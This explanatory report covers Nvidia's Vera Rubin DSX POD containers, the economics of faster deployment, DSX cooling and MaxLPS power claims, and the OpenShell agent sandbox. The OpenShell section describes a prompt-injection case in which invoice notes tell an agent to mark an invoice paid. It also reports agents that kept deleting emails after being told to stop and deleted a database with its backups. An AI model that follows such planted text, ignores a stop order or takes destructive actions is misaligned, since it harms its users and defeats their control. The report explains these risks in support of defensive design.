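Customers can get the racks without waiting for a pod. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, has switched on its first Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Dell supplied the servers. Nscale did not say which of its data centers received them, but it expects to install more around the world in the coming months. The partners have not begun to deliver pods, so Nscale must have installed these systems another way. A company that already has a suitable hall could even start later if it waited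 for a pod due in 2027.

### Which projects it suits

Kerravala has in mind sites of hundreds of megawatts where the owner has land and power but lacks the time for a complete conventional build, or can't expect to get permits quickly. Kerravala thinks telecom companies, sovereign AI projects and "neoclouds" in Europe are in this position. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as Nscale, that mainly rent out GPUs.

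The condition about power matters more than the size. A former factory or power station with a large grid connection but no usable building would be close to ideal, because the owner could put containers on the land instead of building a hall. A project that expects to wait three years for electricity gains little from faster assembly, since it could build a conventional hall in that time. A project delayed mainly by permits also gains little, unless the local authority treats containers more leniently than buildings. Some authorities may, but a site that draws 100 megawatts and has large outdoor coolers is unlikely to escape planning rules just because it uses containers.

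Telecom companies fit the description less well than neoclouds. Many have secure buildings with network links across a country, but few of those buildings have hundreds of megawatts to spare. One or two pods per building, needing about 3 to 6 megawatts, would be more realistic. That is closer to the small sovereign, specialized and edge projects that IDC's analysts had in mind. Kerravala and IDC are probably describing different orders for the same product. A neocloud might buy 50 pods for one site, while a telecom company might buy ten for five sites.

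For smaller orders, saving specialized labor could matter more than saving time. A company that runs hundreds of GPU racks can keep a team that knows how to install them, but a hospital group or ministry that wants a single isolated system would have to hire scarce specialists for one job. The fixed costs are harder on a small buyer, though, because it still has to provide the 800-volt supply and outdoor cooling, and it can't spread the cost of spare pumps, security and maintenance staff over 36 containers.

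Pods may also appeal to buyers who are unsure of future demand because, as TweakPC notes, they can add containers step by step. An owner could start with five pods and buy more once customers arrive, whereas a large hall costs much the same to build whether it is full or half empty. The owner still has to size the land, grid connection and central network for the later pods, or leave room to enlarge them, so expanding in steps postpones spending on computers more than spending on the rest.

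Nvidia recommends the design for large deployments where a predictable schedule, repetition and less work on site are priorities. Predictability may be worth more than the 14 days. A customer who promises capacity from 1 September can plan around an installation that reliably takes three months, but capacity is harder to sell if installation could take anywhere from two weeks to five months.

### Limits on factories, transport and repairs

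Factory assembly removes a bottleneck on site but can create one at the factory. To supply 108 pods for a 300-megawatt site within six months, partners would have to finish about four a week. If each pod spent a week on test at full power, the factory would need more than 9 megawatts for the racks alone, plus the power to cool them. Few assembly plants have that much to spare. Partners could test at lower power or for less time, but they would find fewer faults.

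TweakPC argues that data center construction now delays new capacity more often than hardware shortages do. But Nvidia's supply plans suggest that hardware is still scarce, since companies don't usually plan large expansions for parts they can easily get. According to ServerNews, Nvidia and its suppliers intend to expand production of substrates, the small layered boards beneath the chips, to 2.5 times the current level over three years. They want to increase capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, by more than 300% by 2028. They also plan to make more co-packaged optical modules, which put the parts that convert electrical signals to light right beside a network chip. They plan 15 times as many of these modules by mid-2027 and double that number by the end of 2028.

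A shortage could delay pods more than separate racks. Crews in a conventional hall can install racks as they arrive and start running the first few. A partner that shipped a container with five racks and added the other two later would lose much of the benefit of factory testing, so one missing component could delay all 504 GPUs.

When site work is delayed, for example by transformers arriving three months late, the finished pod sits in a yard while its expensive processors age. Conventional projects have idle hardware too, but their owners can sometimes send racks to another hall, whereas a pod can go only to a site with the right foundation, voltage and pipe connections. Building the pod and preparing the site in parallel saves time when both finish together, so customers will have to watch the site schedule at least as closely as before.

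The 14 days almost certainly exclude shipping. A container built in Taiwan would take more than a month to reach northern Europe by sea. Assembling the pods in Europe would avoid that voyage, though the racks or their parts might still have to come from Taiwan by ship or air. Road delivery also constrains the pod's width, because European Union rules generally limit trucks to 2.55 meters, slightly wider than a standard container. A partner that built a wider pod to give technicians room for repairs would need special permits and perhaps an escort vehicle for every delivery.

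Repairs will begin soon after the pod starts running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, a pod's 504 GPUs would have one about every four days, or roughly three during a two-week startup. Those were older GPUs, and the Rubin racks may do better or worse, but operators should still expect some interruptions in those two weeks. Many interruptions only require a restart, but others require someone to replace a part.

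Large operators keep spare hardware for this. ServerNews has reported that tens of thousands of Nvidia accelerators sit idle in a Meta cluster as replacements for chips that fail. A customer with one pod can't do this on a similar scale. It depends on its partner to keep parts nearby and send a technician quickly, because sending the whole container back to the factory would take far too long except after a disaster. A 36-pod site can justify a permanent repair team and a storeroom, which is another reason to prefer larger orders.

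### The next generation of chips

In 2025 Nvidia planned to introduce its larger Kyber rack in the second half of 2027. If that schedule holds, Kyber will arrive less than a year after the first pods. Partners have to design a container, approve suppliers, train workers and test prototypes before they sell anything, and may have only a short time to recover the cost. If development adds 1% to the price of each pod when a partner sells 360, it adds 10% when the partner sells 36. With 17 partners sharing the market, some could easily sell closer to 36.

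A conventional data center also goes out of date, but its designers can leave part of a hall empty and choose the racks later, as long as they provide enough power and cooling. A pod's manufacturer has to decide on the racks, pipes and cables at the same time. If Nvidia moves a coolant connection late in development, the manufacturer may have to alter the pipework in every container on the production line.

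The pod's connection uses 800-volt direct current, which Nvidia also intends to use for Kyber, so an owner might keep the foundations and much of the power supply and replace only the container. The same grid connection could support fewer of the larger Kyber racks. Nvidia could make replacement much easier by keeping the external connections the same for several generations. It has good reason to, since owners of sites with the right connections are likely customers for the next pod.

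## What an earlier start is worth

In the Berlin keynote, Huang said that a 1-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion and should earn roughly $40 billion a year, so starting a quarter late means about $10 billion in lost revenue. "$10 billion worth of revenue will make anybody anxious," he added, in remarks Kerravala reports. The $50 billion covers the site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the speech, describes the $10 billion as a missed opportunity to earn revenue while delivered hardware waits for crews to connect it.

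The same arithmetic works for a site of any size:

revenue brought forward = revenue per megawatt-year × megawatts × years saved

A megawatt-year, or one megawatt of capacity running for a year, generates $40 million in revenue, according to Huang's figures. Cutting deployment from six months to 14 days saves 168 days, or 0.46 years. That brings forward about $18.4 million in revenue per megawatt.

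One pod needs about 2.77 megawatts by Nvidia's power figure, so its owner would bring forward about $51 million. The owner of a 100-megawatt site would bring forward $1.84 billion, but only if all 36 pods start after 14 days. If six crews each took two weeks per pod, the average pod would start after seven weeks. That would reduce the average time saved to 133 days and the total to about $1.46 billion.

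### What a gigawatt costs

Independent estimates of the construction cost are mostly a little below Huang's. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), puts a 1-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. Its estimate for a 200-megawatt site includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and its systems, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. Epoch's figure is per gigawatt of server power, so the cost per gigawatt of total site power would be lower.

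Bank of America estimated in October 2026 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $49 billion in general and about $57 billion for AI-focused data centers, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of Huang's claim. A year earlier, the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion and Nvidia $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Huang has also used a range of $60–80 billion, cited in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. The Berlin figure is therefore reasonable, and low compared with Nvidia's other estimates.

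The revenue figure looks much more generous. At $40 billion a year, a $50 billion data center would earn back its price in 15 months, before running costs. Few businesses that need this much equipment recover their costs nearly that fast.

### What a megawatt earns

Some customers pay $40 million per megawatt-year. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, told investors it charged about that much for contracts of three to six months signed in the third quarter of 2026. Prices are much lower on longer contracts. IREN, another neocloud, reported just over $20 million on recent three-year deals. From company filings, Cape Fear Advisors calculated an average of $13.45 million for Nscale's contracts and $9.7 million for IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft.

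Nvidia itself rents capacity from IREN for its own research, under a five-year contract worth $18.2–18.7 million per megawatt-year. That is less than half the rate in Huang's example.

Most of these contract prices are per megawatt of computing equipment, but Huang's gigawatt also includes the power for cooling and everything else on the site. IREN uses 1.6 megawatts of site power for each megawatt of computing. At that ratio, Microsoft pays about $6.1 million per megawatt of site power. If CoreWeave's $40 million is also per megawatt of computing, it comes to about $25 million per megawatt of site power.

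*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reaches a similar figure with a different method. Its financial model covers a 100-megawatt data center with Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. With an assumed price of $10 an hour for each GB200, a Blackwell unit, and assumed use of 70%, the site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 million per megawatt-year.

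CoreWeave's revenue was even lower, at roughly $8.3 million per megawatt-year of average active capacity. It took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), while its active power grew from about 1 to 1.5 gigawatts. This probably understates what new hardware earns, because some of the added capacity had barely started and many older contracts have lower prices. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% in July and said its Blackwell and Rubin prices were reaching new highs.

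The table applies the formula to these rates, with 168 days saved in every row.

| Revenue assumption | Per megawatt-year | Brought forward per megawatt | One pod | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | $40m | $18.4m | $51m | $1.84bn |
| Huang, at 70% use | $28m | $12.9m | $36m | $1.29bn |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | $24m | $11.0m | $31m | $1.10bn |
| Half of Huang's figure | $20m | $9.2m | $25m | $0.92bn |
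| Half of Huang's figure, at 70% use | $14m | $6.4m | $18m | $0.64bn |
| CoreWeave, second quarter | $8.3m | $3.8m | $11m | $0.38bn |
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | $6.1m | $2.8m | $8m | $0.28bn |

Partial use of the GPUs matters most to a company that sells tokens, because idle GPUs produce none. A neocloud with a fixed contract usually gets paid whether or not the customer keeps them busy.

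A new site also takes time to fill, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center reaches full capacity roughly a year after it first operates. If revenue rose steadily over that year to Huang's rate, the first 168 days would bring in only about $4.2 million per megawatt. The rest of the $18.4 million would come later, while the earlier site was still earning more than the later one. Pods might shorten this period, since part of it is presumably spent installing more racks.

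An AI developer that sells tokens can earn more from a megawatt than the neocloud that rents it out. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a quarter, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and its capacity is growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026. At that rate, it earns between $13 million and $48 million per megawatt-year, depending on how much of the new capacity was running. Huang's $40 million is within that range, so it may be a fair figure for a successful developer in a shortage. But the likely buyers of pods include neoclouds, which should use rental prices to value an earlier start.

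### Revenue and profit

Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that Nvidia's favored measure, revenue per gigawatt, ignores the investment needed to earn it. The objection also applies here. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a large US data center at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. After that cost, IREN's three-year price of just over $20 million leaves at least $11.5 million a year, while the Microsoft price of $9.7 million leaves $1.2 million. Revenue is about half as high under the Microsoft contract, but the surplus is about 90% lower.

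A shorter assumed chip life can eliminate even that small surplus. Epoch AI's cost estimate rises to about $13 million if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. CoreWeave's margins are also thin. Its adjusted operating income, before interest, was $128 million for the quarter, or 5% of revenue, although the company expects margins to keep growing.

These averages are the right guide to whether a data center is worth building, but they understate the value of an extra day once the hardware is on site, because interest and aging continue whether or not the GPUs run. An idle day saves little except electricity, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at generally less than 10% of revenue for US data centers. The owner therefore keeps most of the revenue from an extra day, provided it is actually an additional day of operation.

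### Postponed or lost

Suppose the GPUs earn money for five years from whenever they start. A delay of 168 days then postpones the income without reducing it. Investors value later money less, and commonly discount it by a fixed rate, say 10% a year. At that rate, five years of revenue at Huang's figure is worth about $159 million per megawatt if it starts now, or about $152 million if it starts 168 days late. The loss is $7 million, well under half of the $18.4 million that the formula gives.

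The owner loses more if newer chips make the old ones worthless on a fixed date. Those 168 days of sales can't be made up later, so the loss is nearly the full $18.4 million. The same is true if a contract has a fixed end date, or if a customer gets tired of waiting and signs with another supplier for five years.

Chips are holding their value better than this pessimistic case assumes. CoreWeave said in August that prices for its older generations were at or above where they were years ago. It has also renewed capacity on the A100, a chip from 2020, for three more years. But these prices depend on a shortage, and nobody knows how long it will last. If prices later fall, a project that starts late misses the months when prices are highest and loses more of its delayed revenue.

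In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt US site $178 million of its lifetime value, a six-month delay $353 million, and a one-year delay $543 million. The site would have earned nearly $1.2 billion in six months of full operation, so each dollar of delayed revenue costs the owner about 30 cents. For a 168-day delay, the loss scales to about $325 million, less than a fifth of the $1.84 billion from Huang's arithmetic.

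This is probably the best available estimate of what the faster start is worth, though it is too low for some owners. The model assumes a site with a 12-year life plus a resale value, and a wealthy owner that pays from its own cash, so it treats most delayed income as postponed rather than lost. A neocloud that borrows at high interest and risks losing its customer would lose more from a delay.

An AI developer might also benefit from an earlier start. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that developers can use early capacity to train better models, which attract customers and help produce the next generation. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic is pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leases because each server that starts sooner could be very profitable. Parekh gives a figure of $1.3 billion for every month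 gained.

### When installation isn't the last step

All of these values assume that installation determines the start date. If a hall is ready but its grid connection will take nine more months, conventional crews can install the racks in time, so a pod brings no revenue forward.

This situation is common, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that connecting to the grid is the biggest problem for most operators. Their main finding is that speed matters more than electricity prices or taxes. That supports Huang's general point, but the finding covers the whole time until a site has power and can run its chips, and installation is only part of that time.

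Faster installation has some value even when the start date depends on the grid connection, because the owner can order the hardware later. Computing equipment costs $28 million per megawatt by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. At 9%, the rate IREN pays on debt for its less creditworthy customers, holding that equipment for 168 days costs about $1.2 million per megawatt in interest. The owner of a pod wouldn't save all of this, since someone also has to pay for the racks while they sit in the partner's factory or on a ship. In a conventional project, too, the chips often arrive near the end of construction, so the hardware may sit idle for less than 168 days.

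### How much extra a container could cost

Partners will set the price of a DSX POD, and none appears to have published one. The estimates above show how much extra a buyer could afford to pay. Under the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, starting 168 days earlier is worth about $3.25 million per megawatt, or $9 million for a pod. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a conventional data center of the same capacity would cost about $114 million, including $36 million for the building and power infrastructure. The buyer would therefore break even if the pod raised the project's total cost by 8%.

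That is equivalent to paying a quarter more for everything except the computing equipment, which leaves a manufacturer a fair amount of room on price, and savings on labor could add to it. But if deployment took three months instead of 14 days, the time saved would be worth only about $4.9 million per pod, and the break-even premium would fall to about 4%. On the same estimate, each day of delay costs the owner of one pod about $54,000, which is a useful starting point for negotiating a penalty clause. Buyers have good reason to cite Huang's arithmetic instead, since it would put the daily cost at about $304,000.

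## How Nvidia's data center designs save power and water

On the day of the keynote, Nvidia also said its wider DSX framework could reduce the water a data center uses for cooling to near zero and produce the same number of tokens with up to 30% less power, according to *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (Gibson, 2026). The equipment that releases heat outdoors provides the water saving, while the power saving comes mainly from software called DSX MaxLPS.

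### From the chip to the outside air

The coolant enters the racks at up to 45°C, absorbs the chips' heat, and transfers it to the building's water loop through a heat exchanger. Pumps send that water outdoors to dry coolers, which work like large car radiators. Fans blow outside air across finned pipes to cool the water, which then flows back indoors. The same water circulates for years, so the system needs little water beyond its first fill and occasional top-ups.

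A conventional cooling tower lets warm water trickle through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the air, so towers work well in hot, dry weather. But the operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates, and regularly drain some of what remains because minerals build up in it.

The warm coolant matters because dry coolers can't cool water below the outside temperature. If the heat exchanger needs a temperature difference of 4°C and the dry cooler 8°C, both ordinary values, coolant at 45°C requires outside air no warmer than 33°C. Coolant at 25°C would require air at 13°C or below, which would rule out dry cooling for most of a German summer.

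On hotter days, operators can run chillers (large refrigeration machines) or spray water to cool the air that enters the dry coolers. Chillers use a lot of electricity, and spraying uses some of the water that the design is meant to save. In its documentation, Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need it for much of the year, including chillers in the worst heat. Ireland rarely reaches 30°C, so Nvidia probably allows wider margins than the estimate above.

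The air-cooled equipment around the racks needs a separate loop of colder water. Verne, which owns the Icelandic campus where Nscale rents space, described a configuration there that is 85% liquid-cooled and 15% air-cooled. Cooling that 15% without chillers would be harder in Spain than in Iceland, where cold air is plentiful.

### Checking the 54 million liters

Nvidia estimates that in a hypothetical 2-gigawatt deployment, DSX would save 54 million liters of water a day, which it equates to the daily use of 180,000 households. Running continuously at 2 gigawatts, the deployment would use 48 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the saving would be about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour.

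A figure of 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour is reasonable for Nvidia's baseline, "conventional cooling-tower-based systems". Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower that removed all its heat by evaporation would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, plus the water it drains. Real towers need less in cool weather, when some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water.

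Most data centers use much less water, because many rely on outside air or chillers for at least part of the year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters of water and used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or about 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour. Per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, Microsoft reported 0.30 liters for its 2024 financial year and Amazon reported 0.15 for 2024. Google, which uses more evaporative cooling, published totals for 2023 that work out to about 0.9 liters per kilowatt-hour.

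| Baseline | Liters per kWh | Liters a day at 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.5 | 72 million |
| Nvidia's estimate | 1.1 | 54 million |
| Google, 2023 | 0.9 | 43 million |
| US average, 2023 | 0.38 | 18 million |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 0.30 | 14 million |
| Amazon, 2024 | 0.15 | 7 million |

Nvidia's estimate is therefore fair for an operator that would otherwise build cooling towers, but it is three times the saving compared with an average US data center. The saving could be even smaller in northern Europe, where operators can cool with outside air for most of the year.

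The estimate also leaves out the water that power stations use. The Berkeley researchers put this at about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour for US data centers, four times Nvidia's saving, although the number depends heavily on how one counts evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. A site that avoids cooling towers but runs chillers all summer might move part of its water use to a power station, unless its electricity comes from wind or solar.

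### How MaxLPS shifts power

MaxLPS stands for Maximum Land Power Shell, after the land, electricity and building that limit a site. Operators traditionally reserve enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at the same time. Racks rarely do that, because GPUs draw less while they wait for data or read from memory. In one example from Nvidia's August technical post, racks with a combined budget of 540 kilowatts leave 170 kilowatts unused, which is enough for another rack.

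The software doesn't send electricity down different cables. It changes the limit on how much power each GPU may draw:

1. A management chip in each server reports how much power its GPUs are using.
2. The software compares this with the power it has allotted to each GPU and rack.
3. It lowers the limits of GPUs that are using less than their share and raises the limits of those that could use more.
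4. It checks that the group's total stays within the budget, then repeats the process.

The loop runs every few seconds, according to a later version of Nvidia's documentation, and hardware protection handles faster power spikes. If every GPU needs full power at once, the software has no spare power to move, so some GPUs have to slow down.

Other researchers have also found the principle useful. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) describes RAPID, a scheme for servers whose eight GPUs share a power limit of 4,800 watts. Some of the GPUs process users' prompts, which takes intense calculation, while others generate the replies, which depends more on memory speed. RAPID can give the two groups different power limits and change how many GPUs do each job, so the server answers more requests on time.

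MaxLPS saves energy by running each GPU below its maximum power. Reaching top speed requires a higher voltage, which raises power use faster than output, so a GPU with a moderate power limit produces more tokens per kilowatt-hour. MaxLPS includes ready-made settings for this, and Nvidia also counts the lower cooling power of 45°C coolant as part of MaxLPS. MaxLPS can also increase output by using reserved but idle power to run more GPUs, but this doesn't save energy because those GPUs consume electricity too.

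Nvidia says MaxLPS and Rubin's other power features would let operators fit 40,000 GPUs into 100 megawatts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, 2026). That is equivalent to 79 DSX PODs, compared with the 36 to 49 estimated above from the racks' listed power. Power use would average 180 kilowatts per rack, including all overhead, so most racks would have to stay well below their maximum most of the time. In its documentation, Nvidia describes the same ratio, 400 GPUs per megawatt, as an illustrative case and notes that Vera Rubin testing is still in progress.

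### Testing the 30% claim

Producing the same tokens with 30% less power means 43% more tokens per unit of energy (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Nvidia also says MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more GPUs into a fixed power budget, which means up to 29% less power per GPU. The two savings figures, 30% and 29%, are probably versions of the same claim.

In Nvidia's own tests, MaxLPS cut the power an operator reserves for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts, or 26%, without reducing the rack's output. For the older GB200 rack, it cut reserved power from 125 to 90 kilowatts, or 28%. Reserving less power frees capacity for other racks, but it doesn't by itself reduce the power the machines use or lower the electricity bill.

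Nscale's test in Iceland is the most informative because it measured both output and power. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe's AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026), Nscale compared 140 GPUs under fixed limits with 192 GPUs under MaxLPS, each with 264.4 kilowatts reserved. Output rose from about 1.08 million to 1.62 million tokens a second, while measured power rose from 166.2 to 198.9 kilowatts. Lambda, an American cloud company, ran 19 servers on the power previously reserved for 16.

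The last two columns of the table convert each result into the power saved for the same number of tokens.

| Test | Extra machines | Extra tokens | Saving in reserved power | Saving in measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | 37% | 49% | 33% | 20% |
| Lambda | 19% | 24% | 19% | 19% |

Nscale's result exceeds Nvidia's 30% if that figure refers to reserved power, but falls well short if it refers to electricity consumed. Even the 20% saving may overstate the software's effect. The 52 added GPUs produced about a third more tokens each than the original 140, perhaps because some of the original GPUs were doing less productive work. If the added GPUs had only matched the originals, at the same measured power, the saving would have been about 13%.

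The extra output also made some users wait longer. The slowest 1% of requests had waited at least 15.7 seconds for their first token, and that minimum rose by 17%, to about 18 seconds. Typical waits changed by less than 5%. The longer delays would hardly matter for an agent that works overnight, but they could matter for a voice assistant.

Neither operator ran an unchanged workload and measured how much less electricity it used, which would have tested the 30% claim directly. Both tested MaxLPS on chips older than Vera Rubin. Lambda used Blackwell systems, and Nscale did not switch on its first Vera Rubin racks until November.

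The full benefit depends on several other conditions:

- The workload has to be mostly inference. Training keeps GPUs closer to full power, so there is less to redistribute.
- The site needs cooling designed for 45°C coolant, and enough space and network capacity for the extra racks.
- The wiring and cooling near each rack still have to handle its maximum power, so the savings apply to the site's total supply and not to every component.
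- The previous setup has to have been wasteful. An operator that already caps its GPUs at an efficient setting has less to gain.

Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a test procedure for customers, compares three unmanaged racks with four managed ones on the same power budget for at least an hour. In it, Nvidia tells operators to treat 40% more computing "only as an experiment starting point", which is more cautious than its marketing. The power software is a developer preview, and Nvidia says customers should not use it in production except in an authorized collaboration.

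### Which European operators use DSX

Nvidia named CoreWeave, Firmus, Nscale and Google Cloud as leading partners in Europe that are "planning to adopt" DSX. Only Nscale is a European company, though the others may use DSX at European sites. A longer list of companies "exploring" MaxLPS also includes Lambda, IREN, Sharon AI and Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam.

Earlier in 2026, Nvidia said CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and others were "deploying core components" of DSX, including MaxLPS, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories*. That is a stronger claim than "exploring", which fits better with software that is still in preview. It is therefore too early to say that European operators have adopted the power software for routine use, and Nvidia's announcement gives no measured water savings from any of them.

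Nebius has helped test a related idea, reducing a data center's power demand when the grid is under strain. Over five days in December 2025, a cluster of 96 GPUs in London went through more than 200 simulated grid events and cut its power by up to 40% while critical work continued, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. Nvidia presents this as an early trial of DSX Flex, its software for responding to the grid, but National Grid says the trial tested software from the startup Emerald AI. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), written by the American electricity research institute EPRI with the other participants, presents such data centers as a way to connect large users before the grid can expand. The trial is good evidence that a small cluster can adjust its demand quickly, but it doesn't show a reduction in total energy use, since an operator may run the postponed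 work later.

### Why efficiency need not reduce electricity use

An operator with 100 megawatts and a 30% saving could produce the same number of tokens with 70 megawatts, or keep using 100 and produce 43% more. Nvidia mostly markets the second option, which lets it sell more GPUs for the same amount of power. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* describes MaxLPS as a response to the difficulty of getting more electricity, which it says may be the central economic problem for developers of AI data centers.

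The Iceland test is a small example. Each token took less energy, so Nscale could have produced its original output with about 133 kilowatts instead of 166. But it added GPUs, and the site's power use rose 20%, to 199 kilowatts.

Greater efficiency can increase total consumption, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Total energy is the number of tokens times the energy per token, so a 30% saving per token lowers the total only if output grows by less than 43%. Nvidia says its chips' inference output per megawatt has risen a millionfold over six generations, yet data centers use far more electricity than before. Nscale doubled its active AI chips from 25,000 to 50,000 in two and a half months and plans to have 461,000, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). If those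 chips were all alike, doubling them would raise electricity use by 40% even if each used 30% less.

Efficiency explains only part of the growth in electricity use, because demand for tokens would probably have grown anyway. Without better chips and software, each token would take more power. Adding GPUs to an existing site may also avoid the need for a new data center elsewhere, with its own cooling and grid connection.

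Still, operators have little financial reason to leave the saved power unused. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, leaving one megawatt unused saves about $0.7 million a year. Using it to run GPUs rented out at IREN's recent three-year price would earn about $11.5 million a year after costs, by the estimates in the previous section.

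## How the OpenShell software confines an AI agent

Much of the extra output from more efficient data centers will go to AI agents. OpenShell checks each agent's actions against rules in software that the agent cannot modify, so a model's output cannot change those rules.

Agents need broad access to be useful. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, points out in *OpenShell on Kubernetes* (2026) that agents run commands, install software and open network connections, often after processing text they have just downloaded.

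Text that an agent downloads is a risk because a model processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Suppose a company's agent reads customer invoices and lists the overdue ones. A customer could use the order notes, which appear on the invoice, to tell the agent to mark it as paid. The model might follow that line as if the company had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

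### Prompts, training and outside enforcement

The simplest way to restrict the invoice agent is to write "never change an invoice" in its prompt, the text the model receives before it starts. This usually works, but the model can still break the rule, and a long task gives it many chances to do so. An agent that broke the rule on one step in 1,000 would have a 39% chance of breaking it at least once in 500 steps (1 − 0.999^500, treating the steps as independent). *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) says that instructions may also be lost in a long conversation, because agent software sometimes condenses older text.

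Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful actions. Unlike an instruction, this training can't drop out of the conversation, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Training also happens before the company sets up its agent, so the developer can't know that the agent is allowed to read invoices but not change them.

Lambert cites two failures from 2026. In February, an agent began mass-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, even though Yue had told it to stop. In April, a company founder said an agent had deleted the company's main database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A read-only rule enforced outside the agent would have blocked that call whatever the model generated, provided someone had written the rule beforehand.

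Nvidia's product page, *OpenShell*, describes the software's rule enforcement as "deterministic governance", which means that the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. When Nvidia launched the software, it compared the design to a browser tab, where a web page runs its own code but the browser controls which files and devices that code can reach.

Nvidia designed OpenShell to treat the agent as untrusted for the whole task, however well the model behaves. Good prompts and training still help, because an agent that rarely attempts forbidden actions gets more work done.

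### From alpha release to shared project

Nvidia set up OpenShell's code repository on 24 February 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. It introduced the software as an early preview in March, which Digital Watch covered in *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents*. In its early instructions, Nvidia called OpenShell "alpha software" for one developer, one environment and one gateway.

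Nvidia licenses OpenShell under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, even in a competing product, as long as they keep the legal notices. The open code also helps with security because, as Nvidia points out, a company's compliance staff can inspect both the rules and how OpenShell enforces them.

Nvidia's manual had reached version 0.1.2 by 29 September. *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in Agent Security Index's directory of security tools, lists version 0.1.6 on 27 October and 0.1.7 on 3 November. Developers commonly use numbers below 1.0 for software that may still change how it works, and version 0.1.7 changed the logs in a way that broke some existing setups.

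On 10 November, Nvidia contributed OpenShell to CNCF. In *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, Barkley (2026) writes that organizations that build OpenShell into their products will now govern the project. CNCF (2026) accepted it as a "Sandbox project", the level for experimental projects that few organizations have tested in production. The name is unrelated to OpenShell's own sandboxes.

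OpenShell has developed quickly from a tool for one person into one for whole companies, but it is still new. In early November, Agent Security Index had no laboratory tests of OpenShell or any other tool in its directory.

### The invoice policy

Four components put a policy into effect. The sandbox restricts files and programs, the supervisor checks network requests, the gateway manages many sandboxes, and the policy prover examines the policies.

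The policy is a text file. In plain words, one for the invoice agent could look like this:

| Area | What the agent may do | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the programs it needs; read and write in one working folder | No |
| Processes | Run programs as an ordinary user, without administrator rights | No |
| Network | Send read requests to the invoice addresses of the billing service | Yes |
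| Passwords | Use the billing password at the billing service only | Yes |
| AI model | Send text to the company's own model server | Yes |

OpenShell denies any action that its rules don't allow. If the billing company adds a bulk-delete function next month, the agent cannot use it until someone adds a rule allowing it. If OpenShell instead blocked only listed actions, the agent could use the new function until someone noticed it and added it to the list.

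Because access is denied by default, an agent also stops whenever its operator has forgotten to allow something it needs. Nvidia's *What is the best way to test sandbox policies in audit mode* (2026) recommends watching denied connections as they occur and updating the policy without restarting the sandbox. This is practical, but an operator who approves every denied connection to keep the agent running will have a policy that blocks very little.

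### What the sandbox restricts

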